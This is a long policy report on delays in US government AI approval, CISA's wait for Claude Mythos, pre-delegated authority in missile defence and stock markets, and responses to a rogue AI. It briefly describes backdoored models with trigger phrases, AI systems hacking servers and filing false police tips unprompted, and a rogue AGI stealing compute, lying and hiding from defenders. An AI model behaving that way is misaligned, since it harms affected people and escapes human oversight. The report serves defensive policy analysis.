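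Some of ChatGPT's 203 days went into engineering. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the Pentagon needed a version separate from the commercial one. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, which involves finding computing power and tracking what each user may see. The National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. In June an OpenAI official expected a launch in early July, but the work took about eight weeks longer.

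Google says its approvals are quicker because it separates government data with software on its ordinary cloud instead of building separate data centres. Google has an interest in saying so, but FedRAMP also concluded that its own old requirements had pushed companies into making government versions of their products that were worse and more expensive.

The Pentagon could also start its security checks earlier. According to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026), the Trump administration reviewed GPT-5.6 before its public release. If the Pentagon's security staff had started during that review, they might have finished much of their work by 9 July.

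Outsiders may now find it harder to follow progress. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the AI office is now the Super Intelligence Office and that its website no longer names anyone below its top two officials.

### Approved models and downloadable ones

If approval takes long enough, an agency's sanctioned AI could be weaker than a model that anyone can download. Whether this happens depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and estimates differ:

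- Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its combined index of capabilities.
- Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggested three to five months in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.
- *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

The private tests may be more reliable, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. But for hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months is closer to the public test results.

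In the table, approval of a new frontier model starts on the day of its public release. The table compares the approved model with the best open-weight model available on the day staff first get it.

| Approval time | If open models trail by 4 months (122 days) | If they trail by 9 months (274 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 days (GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT Enterprise) | Approved model 96 days ahead | 248 days ahead |
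| 56 days (Gemini 3.1 Pro on GenAI.mil) | 66 days ahead | 218 days ahead |
| 210 days (federal average) | 88 days behind | 64 days ahead |

At the average pace of 210 days, a model is already behind on the shorter estimate when it is approved. If its replacement also takes 210 days, the first model will be 420 days old by the time the replacement is approved, which is about ten months behind on the shorter estimate and about five months behind on the longer one.

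This is too pessimistic for a service that already has approval and can change models with a notification. It applies better to a new product, and even one that moves through approval quickly could struggle. If the steps don't overlap, two months to meet FedRAMP's requirements, one month for its review and two months for an agency's authority to operate (ATO) total five months, one month longer than Epoch AI's four-month gap.

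On 31 August, the GPT-5.4 that Pentagon staff had just received was about level with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on an index cited by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The Pentagon may have had a different variant of GPT-5.4 from the one ranked, and its staff could also use Gemini 3.1 Pro. Officials told Nextgov/FCW that they don't want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat, so a lag there affects office work more than defence.

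An attacker who downloaded a model such as Kimi K3 would still have to rent or steal expensive servers to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. A government with far more servers could get more out of a slightly weaker model than the attacker could out of Kimi K3. But every day spent waiting for approval would hurt the government if it faced a rogue AI that was itself a frontier model.

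### What the reviews protect against

The best argument for reviewing a system before use is that nobody can take back leaked data. Staff paste documents into chatbots, and a provider could store the text or train a later model on it. FedRAMP's priority list therefore requires providers to guarantee that nothing a model learns from a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without permission. An agency has to settle how a provider will handle its data before staff enter any documents, but it shouldn't have to repeat that review for every new model.

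Compromised models are harder to deal with. Most of the 287 controls apply to the computers and accounts around a model, so they can stop an intruder from replacing the model or reading its logs. But a model whose training made it misbehave only when its input contains a certain phrase could pass them all. Running an open-weight model on the agency's own machines would keep the data inside, but the agency would still have to trust whoever trained it. The NSA's search for ways a model could escape does limit what a compromised model could do.

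Reusing a security assessment preserves most of the protection for features that are the same everywhere, such as a provider's encryption. It does less for those that vary between agencies, such as which records a chatbot can open, and any fault the assessor missed reaches every agency that relied on the result. By April, GenAI.mil's users had built more than 100,000 AI agents, which can carry out tasks by themselves and are cleared for the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. No office could give each agent a 210-day review, but an agent that can change records is riskier than a chatbot that only answers questions.

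Unlike a single assessment, continuous monitoring can catch flaws that nobody knew about at the time of approval, but only if somebody reads the notices and can switch the system off. Kelley notes that GPT-5.6 became available for government work only weeks after one of OpenAI's advanced models was involved in an autonomous digital attack. If OpenAI only had to notify its customers of the new model, no official had to decide whether that attack mattered. Agencies could keep most of the speed by giving each new model to a small group first, without the power to change records, much as CrowdStrike now releases its detection rules in stages.

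## The US cyber defence agency's wait for Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can quickly find and exploit software flaws. The NSA, part of the Pentagon, was using it within 12 days. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, got access after about 64 days. An authorization to operate (ATO) takes longer, 210 days on average, and earlier Claude models already had a high level of FedRAMP approval. The delay seems to have come mostly from a legal dispute, the model's restricted release and a lack of clear instructions from the White House, though much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials.

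| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders every agency to stop using Anthropic's products |
| 3 March | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 26 March | A judge in California blocks both measures |
| 7 April | Anthropic gives selected organizations Mythos Preview |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington leaves a second designation in force |
| 21 April | News reports say that CISA lacks the model, while the NSA and the Commerce Department have it |
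| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order on AI security |
| About 10 June | CISA gets full access |
| 6 July | News reports say that CISA is using Mythos to audit government code |
| 27 August | The California judge rules the government's measures unlawful |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the second designation |

### A dispute over two uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI portal, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did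 not account for what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon objected to giving a company a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If so, the military would have had to wait for the company's permission during an operation. The Pentagon also considered the two forbidden uses too vaguely defined, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*.

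On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave those that already relied on it, like the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under a law that Congress had written to keep out suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage.

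Agencies obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Claude on its shared AI service the same day. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, ordered all its users blocked from Anthropic's tools. A large bureaucracy can evidently act within hours when the president gives the order and staff only have to switch something off.

### Two designations and two courts

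Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation. That was 12 days before the release of Mythos Preview, so the government-wide ban was never in force during CISA's wait.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend this designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. According to MeriTalk, the judges said Anthropic had not shown that the dispute was chilling its speech. The ruling kept the company out of Pentagon contracts, but it could still do business with the rest of the government.

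The law therefore explains little about who got the model. According to two anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the NSA was using it by 19 April, while its parent department was arguing in court that Anthropic was a danger. CISA did not have it, even though the remaining designation did not cover its parent department. But the dispute may have slowed CISA indirectly. Officials who had just blocked Anthropic's tools on the president's orders had good reason to want clear permission before unblocking them, despite what a judge in California had said.

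Both cases continued after CISA got access. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, so the remaining worry was that a future version might arrive with hidden limits. The government cited a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the CDC thought it was deliberate. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

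The Washington judges took the worry about future versions more seriously. On 25 September they upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

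### A short list of recipients

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because criminals could use it to break into computers. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to more than 40 companies and organizations so they could find and fix their own flaws first. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, says that partners work in secure environments with strict access controls. It also cites a Reuters report of 22 April that unauthorized users had gained access to the model through an outside vendor. Every extra recipient makes that more likely, which is a good reason to keep the list short but a weaker reason to leave out CISA, because banks and power companies look to it for advice on which threats to deal with first.

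Axios' *Scoop* of 21 April cited two anonymous sources who said CISA was not on the list. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly trying the model, and Lin's ruling cites news reports that NASA had begun to deploy it. Anthropic said it had briefed CISA on the model's abilities, so detection took almost no time. Decision and authorization took up nearly all of the 64 days. Nobody has said publicly whether CISA asked for access in April or, if it did, who refused. CISA and Anthropic declined to comment.

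In mid-April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, wrote in an email that officials wanted safeguards in place before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". A spokesperson for the White House budget office, where Barbaccia works, then denied that it was giving agencies any access, in Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*. The same day, 17 April, Amodei had a meeting at the White House that both sides called productive. Later that month, according to anonymous sources in another Axios *Scoop*, officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation.

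Many agency technology chiefs blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* relies on five anonymous sources. One described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and said many chiefs were "arbitrarily blocked" from a tool that private companies were using. Another said nobody had briefed them. Anthropic held its own briefings for the technology chiefs in early May.

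But another of the five said that the office had sometimes lobbied for wider access, and Axios named its director, Sean Cairncross, among the officials negotiating it. Both accounts could be true. The office may have told agencies not to negotiate for themselves because it wanted to negotiate for everyone, and without regular updates the agencies would have noticed only the prohibition. The office did not respond to Defense One's questions.

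CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff, and Trump had proposed cutting its next budget by as much as $707 million. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers in April that its resources were "more limited than I would like". A short-staffed agency may be slower to pursue a new tool, but Axios could not tell whether CISA's troubles had delayed its access.

### The June order and memorandum

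The executive order of 2 June encourages developers to submit powerful new models for a 30-day government review before releasing them publicly. Trump soon followed it with a memorandum meant to speed up the use of advanced AI by the military and intelligence agencies. The Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in the same week as the order, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026).

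Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* reports that CISA received full access around 10 June, citing a US official and a second person. On 11 June, however, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) still described the matter as under discussion. CISA got access about eight days after the executive order, but nobody has confirmed that the order led to it. The order dealt with reviewing models before release, and the memorandum with military and intelligence agencies, whereas CISA is a civilian agency. A week after CISA got the model, the National Cyber Director's office had still not set clear limits on how to use it, according to the US official.

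The order could shorten the next wait, because the government would see a new model before its release. The NSA has taken a key role in the testing, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But developers can decline to take part, and a review tied to public release might miss a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released publicly. CISA might also have to wait again even if the NSA had the model, as happened in April.

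Agencies could also lose access they already had. In mid-June the administration used export controls to restrict two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. The White House demanded that Anthropic stop foreigners from using it, which led to a worldwide shutdown of Fable for about two weeks. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA kept its access because it was using the older Mythos Preview.

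### What CISA found

By early July CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests security across the government, was scanning government code with Mythos. *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), a Reuters story in Insurance Journal, attributes this to three anonymous people, two of whom said the team had already found a large number of flaws. CISA therefore had results less than four weeks after getting access, whether or not the White House had given it instructions.

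Reuters could not establish how much code the team had checked or how serious the flaws were. As of early December, neither CISA nor any other civilian agency appears to have published results, so outsiders can't tell how many of the flaws were real or how many the agencies have fixed.

### Whether the wait did any harm

Nobody has publicly linked a breach to the nine-week wait, but this is only mildly reassuring. An intruder who uses an unknown flaw may go unnoticed for months, and investigators could rarely prove that Mythos would have found the flaw first.

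If the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag held for Mythos Preview, attackers with downloadable models would have had something similar between early August and early November. CISA's wait would then have used up 30% to 52% of the time before attackers caught up.

Suppose CISA finds a batch of flaws on its first day with the model, and agencies fix half of them within Moody's median of 87 days.

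| CISA gets access | Half the flaws fixed by | If attackers catch up on 7 August | If they catch up on 7 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 3 July | 35 days early | 127 days early |
| 10 June | 5 September | 29 days late | 63 days early |

The wait turned a comfortable margin into a month of exposure under the shorter estimate, but did little damage under the longer one. The 87-day figure may be too low, because Moody's measured how long owners take to install existing patches, whereas agencies would have to write the fixes for their own code.

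Access to Mythos also does not fix flaws by itself. One of Defense One's sources said the model was "not some magical silver bullet", because agencies still have to check each reported flaw and decide what to do about it. System owners were already falling behind on known flaws, so many new findings would join a backlog. New findings would help most if they revealed flaws more dangerous than those already waiting.

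Agencies could get some of the benefit without the model. Several technology chiefs asked companies to tell them about new flaws as early as possible and worked on patching faster. That helps with commercial software, but outside companies usually cannot access the government's own code, which CISA eventually used Mythos to check.

Caution might have justified part of the wait. A list of unfixed flaws in government software would be very valuable to a foreign spy, and the reported break-in through a vendor showed that access controls could fail. A nine-week wait would have been reasonable if it had produced good rules on who could run the scans and where to keep the results, but CISA got the model before the White House had given the agency clear rules.

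## Authority granted in advance for fast defence

CISA waited nine weeks for Mythos, partly because the White House had given agencies no clear permission to deal with Anthropic. Pre-delegated authority avoids such waits by giving people permission, before a crisis, to act without asking again when stated conditions are met. Navies, nuclear commanders and stock exchanges have used it for decades because they expected events to move too fast for them to seek approval.

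Machines often carry out fast defensive actions. A human in the loop must approve each action before the machine takes it, while a human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can stop it.

### Twenty-five seconds of warning

Many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the waves, so a ship's radar can't detect them until they cross the horizon. A radar 10 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 3 metres when it is about 20 km away (4.12 × (√10 + √3) ≈ 20, with heights in metres and the answer in kilometres).

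| | Subsonic missile, 300 m/s | Supersonic missile, 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first sight to impact | 67 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Time left to launch an interceptor | 45 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Time to cross the last 1.5 km | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

The second row assumes an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second and has to hit the missile 5 km from the ship. In those 14 seconds, the crew has to confirm that the radar track is real, identify it and fire. If eight missiles arrive together, an officer who approves each shot has less than two seconds per missile.

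The US military began automating air defence after the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, according to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank (CNAS, 2021). Aegis, the Navy's main air-defence system, can track more than 100 targets at once. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes its modes. The crew can identify every tracked object by hand, or Aegis can pick out the threats and leave the firing to the crew. In Auto-Special mode, Aegis fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless somebody stops it.

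Phalanx is a radar-guided gun for shooting down missiles that get past all other defences. It searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has hit them, all on its own, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). It fires 75 rounds a second from a magazine of 1,550, so a gun that malfunctioned and kept firing would run out of ammunition after about 21 seconds.

The ship's captain decides when to switch on the automatic modes. The captain therefore makes the decision to shoot while there is still time to think, but that decision covers a class of objects instead of a single one the captain can examine.

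Authority granted in advance helps only if people use it. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The captain needed no further permission to defend his ship, but its Phalanx anti-missile gun was on standby and the crew never fired it.

### Soldiers, nuclear commanders and stock exchanges

Other institutions have written advance permissions with very different triggers and limits.

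| | Trigger | Permitted action | Limits | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic missile defence | A track meets preset criteria | Fire at it | The area and criteria the captain chose | The crew |
| Self-defence rules | A hostile act or a show of hostile intent | Use force | Only what is necessary and proportionate, after a warning if there is time | The commander on the scene, or a superior |
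| Eisenhower's nuclear instructions | An attack, with no time to get the president's decision | Use nuclear weapons | Named commanders and listed situations | The president, if anyone can reach him |
| Stock-market circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Halt trading | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | It ends by itself, and regulators can change the rule |

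The American military's standing rules of engagement give commanders the right and the duty to defend their units. Commanders may fire first if they judge that the enemy is about to attack. The officials who approved the shoot-down order on September 11 had to make that judgement themselves, during the attack.

President Eisenhower approved advance authority to use nuclear weapons in 1957, and detailed instructions followed in 1959. He feared that a surprise attack could kill the president or cut him off, leaving nobody able to order a response, but he also worried that a commander might do something foolish. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who faced a large Soviet attack and couldn't reach the president could start a nuclear war. By 1968 the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack left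 the president dead or missing, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. President Johnson had the instructions changed.

A commander could use the authority only after failing to get a decision from the president, so the president was least able to stop such a response when the authority applied. Secrecy also kept outsiders from pointing out the flaws.

The stock-market rule has the clearest trigger, since anyone can check whether an index has fallen by 7%. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day at any hour. Regulators tightened the thresholds after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2021) recounts how an automated program took 20 minutes to complete a sale that would normally have taken hours,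 and how other trading programs seem to have made the fall worse, though researchers still dispute the cause. The crash did not trigger the market-wide halts then in force, but a futures exchange in Chicago paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover.

### The trading halts of March 2020

The 7% rule stopped American trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On 9, 12 and 16 March the index fell further after the halt and closed down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0%. On 18 March it recovered some of its losses and closed down 5.2%. The halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened, before many stocks had traded.

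The halts were meant to give people time to check their positions and find buyers, not to stop the decline, which continued until 23 March. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, and found no significant sign that traders had rushed to sell before the threshold was reached. The exchanges were judging their own system, and there is no way to know what would have happened without it. But at worst, the halts deprived the market of an hour of trading spread over four days.

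Even a mild measure can backfire, as one did in China. In January 2016 its stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The two thresholds were so close that after the first halt traders had a strong incentive to sell before the second. On 7 January the market closed for the day after about 15 minutes of actual trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, four days after it took effect, and the market opened normally the next morning.

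### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air flight took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain had given the order himself, believing he was defending his ship against a fighter.

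The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked correctly. Its data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members told the captain it was a fighter descending. Kahn and colleagues blame extreme stress. The crew was already in a fight, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and everyone aboard knew what had happened to the Stark. The Navy also trained its crews to put their own judgement ahead of the system's output, so excessive trust in automation is a poor explanation.

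*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on procurement officials and contractors, whose choices about software can make such accidents more likely. Some details support this. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare successive altitude readings during the battle. The system had also reassigned the airliner's original track number to a distant American jet that was descending, which may explain the false report.

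Either way, having a human in the loop did not prevent the disaster. Waiting a few more minutes might have, since the airliner was flying a scheduled route and would soon have passed overhead. But the captain believed he had no time left, and if the plane had been a fighter, he could have lost his ship by waiting.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's counterpart to Aegis. During the invasion of Iraq it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

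On 22 March 2003 a Patriot crew fired at a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait. Their radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. According to the British Ministry of Defence, they sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically and got no reply. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and had less than a minute to decide. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf, so the battery was working in "autonomous mode", cut off from the wider network, though the crew still made the decision to fire.

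American investigators found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and both countries' inquiries agreed that the crew had followed the rules. This suggests that the problem lay in the rules and the Patriot system. The British board found that Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were generic rather than tailored to those Iraq might have. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, wrote that the friend-or-foe equipment had also performed very poorly in training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the equipment.

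Commanders then kept the batteries on standby. On 2 April one of them showed a false track of an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of interference between radars. The operator switched the battery to "ready" as a precaution. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired at once, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18.

Investigators blamed training as well as technology. Kahn and colleagues note that Army doctrine made automatic engagement the default and that instructors relied on rote drills. Operators learned to react quickly and trust the system, a habit known as automation bias. SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board thought Patriot had too much autonomy and its operators too small a role. In the Tornado case, however, the operators had the final say and approved the system's incorrect assessment.

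The two losses made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements and about one in 20,000 of the 41,000 sorties flown by coalition aircraft. The second figure is the better guide to how often a trigger misfires when harmless objects vastly outnumber real threats.

CNAS credits people with preventing further losses, because they could see that something was wrong and hold the batteries back. It adds that a thousand copies of one program can make the same mistake at once, while people tend to make different ones. CrowdStrike's faulty rules caused this kind of simultaneous failure on 8.5 million computers.

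### What human-control rules require

US policy does not require a human in the loop for every weapon, though officials and commentators often say it does. Horowitz (2025), who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, calls this a requirement "that doesn't even exist" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

That policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and leaves "appropriate" undefined. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the directive makes several exceptions:

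- Defensive weapons can skip this senior review if an operator supervises them, they protect a crewed ship, vehicle or base from sudden or massed attack, and they aim at objects such as missiles and not at people. This description fits Phalanx and Aegis.
- The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.
- Autonomous cyber tools fall outside the directive altogether.

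The last exception would matter most against a rogue AI, because a military program that attacked the AI's servers would probably count as a cyber tool. Other laws and orders would still apply to the program. For nuclear weapons, the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review did promise to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

Congress may tighten these rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to intervene or end an attack, but a person still wouldn't have to approve each shot. The military would keep records of how weapons selected targets and a database of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban AI from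 deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

Civilian rules are similar. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid, be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. This amounts to a human on the loop. For systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act does not cover military or national security uses.

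White House memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 for US civilian agencies, defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, monitor them and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

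Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed human control in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". It is unclear from either phrase whether a captain who switches on Phalanx and watches it is involved enough.

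### Too few people to review

Human review also requires enough staff to carry it out. On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" after staff cuts. According to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), he added that AI agents should have minimal privileges and should run without a person only where an agency has analysed its networks, manages risk well and keeps a buffer zone between its systems and the outside. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping humans in the loop.

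Suppose AI agents propose 5,000 actions a day and a careful check of each takes two minutes. Checking them all would take 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If staff cuts leave seven people, each action gets 40 seconds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had less than a minute. The agency would still formally have a human in the loop, but most of the checks would be of little use.

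CNA (2018), a research organization that studied civilian casualties, reached a similar conclusion about soldiers. It found that having a person at the trigger would not eliminate the risk to civilians. It also found that settling some critical questions earlier, so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure, had worked better in Afghanistan.

### When advance authority is worth the risk

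Suppose a fraction *q* of alarms are real attacks. Acting at once prevents damage *D* if the attack is real and does harm *C* if it isn't. Compared with waiting for approval, advance authority is worth having if

*q* × *D* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

If 5% of alarms are real, the damage prevented by acting on a real alarm has to be more than 19 times the harm of acting on a false one. If half are real, it only has to be greater than that harm.

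A measurable trigger can raise *q*, because officials can test it beforehand on harmless cases. They could have run Patriot's criteria against recordings of friendly aircraft, but nobody can test a captain's sense of hostile intent that way. A measurable trigger is also easier to exploit, because an attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it or set off false alarms until the defenders switch the system off. Someone therefore needs authority to act below the threshold and to suspend the rule if it misfires.

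*C* is lower when an action can be reversed. Exchanges could tolerate four halts in ten days because trading resumed after each one, while the crew of the Vincennes could not undo their single mistake. A time limit also lowers *C* because it ends a mistake even if nobody has noticed it. If wrongly disconnecting a server costs $10,000 an hour and officials take three days to review the case, the mistake costs $720,000. If the server reconnects after an hour unless a person renews the order, the mistake costs $10,000. But a real attack may resume when the hour is up, so someone has to be on duty to renew the order.

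Reviewing an action afterwards improves the next decision, but only if there are records of what triggered the action and whether the threat was real, and the reviewer can change the rule. China's regulator withdrew its trading rule within four days, whereas the faults in the nuclear instructions lasted for years.

Automatic missile defence fails the reversibility test, but it can still be justified at sea. Very few harmless objects fly towards a warship just above the waves at 800 metres per second, so *q* is high, and *D* may be the loss of the whole crew. Over Kuwait, where friendly aircraft were constantly passing, the same kind of permission needed much narrower criteria.

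## Institutional response to a rogue AI

A ship's captain can authorize a gun in advance to fire on anti-ship missiles because they look much alike on radar. Officials facing a rogue AI would first have to recognize that it was rogue, and so far they have mostly practised this in exercises. In 2026, AI systems being tested broke into one company's servers and sent a false tip to a police website without anyone telling them to. The dates of these incidents show how long people took to notice, stop and report them.

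### The case that defenders would lose

Governments and large companies would have their own AI, perhaps as capable as any rogue one, but Byrnes (2022) doubts that this would protect them. His *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* is about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that could do most of the intellectual work people do. He argues that in many scenarios good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones, because attacking is easier than defending, resources are limited and people would not trust even a good AGI enough.

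It would be reasonable to distrust an AI that could hunt a hostile program across the world's networks. It would need access to other people's computers, and it could do enormous damage with that access if its developers had misjudged it. Careful owners would therefore give it less access than the job required. In another essay, which Max Ra quotes on the AI Alignment Forum, Byrnes adds that an out-of-control AGI could steal resources and lie to people and institutions. Such an AGI would also not have to get different groups of people to agree.

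The law would hold defenders back too. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum essay, points out that a defensive AI answers to people whom a court can hold liable. It compares the legal forms such an AI might take:

- A private security company can protect its clients' machines but has few legal options on anyone else's.
- A police force has to wait for a crime, and its powers end at the border.
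- An army can act abroad, though usually not against its own citizens, and another state may treat what it does as an act of war.

A rogue AI running on rented servers in three countries would be partly out of each country's reach. Its owner may also refuse to stop it because he thinks it harmless or wants it to take over. Legislators could give defensive AI more freedom, but according to the essay, looser rules might themselves threaten the public.

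Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The remaining options are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that do not let people correct them. He thinks governments and companies are unlikely to take them. An AI that nobody could correct would not wait for human approval, but nobody could fix it if its judgement turned out to be wrong. Relying on one would therefore be the least reversible way to grant authority in advance.

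### What defenders have on their side

Defenders would start with far more computing power than a rogue AI, but how much time this gives them depends on how fast the AI grows. If they have 1,000 times as much and the AI doubles its computing power relative to theirs every month, it catches up in ten months, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. If it doubles every week, it catches up in ten weeks, roughly as long as CISA waited for Claude Mythos. Making the lead ten times larger adds only three or four doublings.

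Weekly doubling would be hard to keep up, though, because computers have owners, who notice when a stranger uses their machines or doesn't pay the bill. Defenders can also close accounts, freeze payments and disconnect machines. Having to hide would also slow the AI down, because every theft or purchase might expose it.

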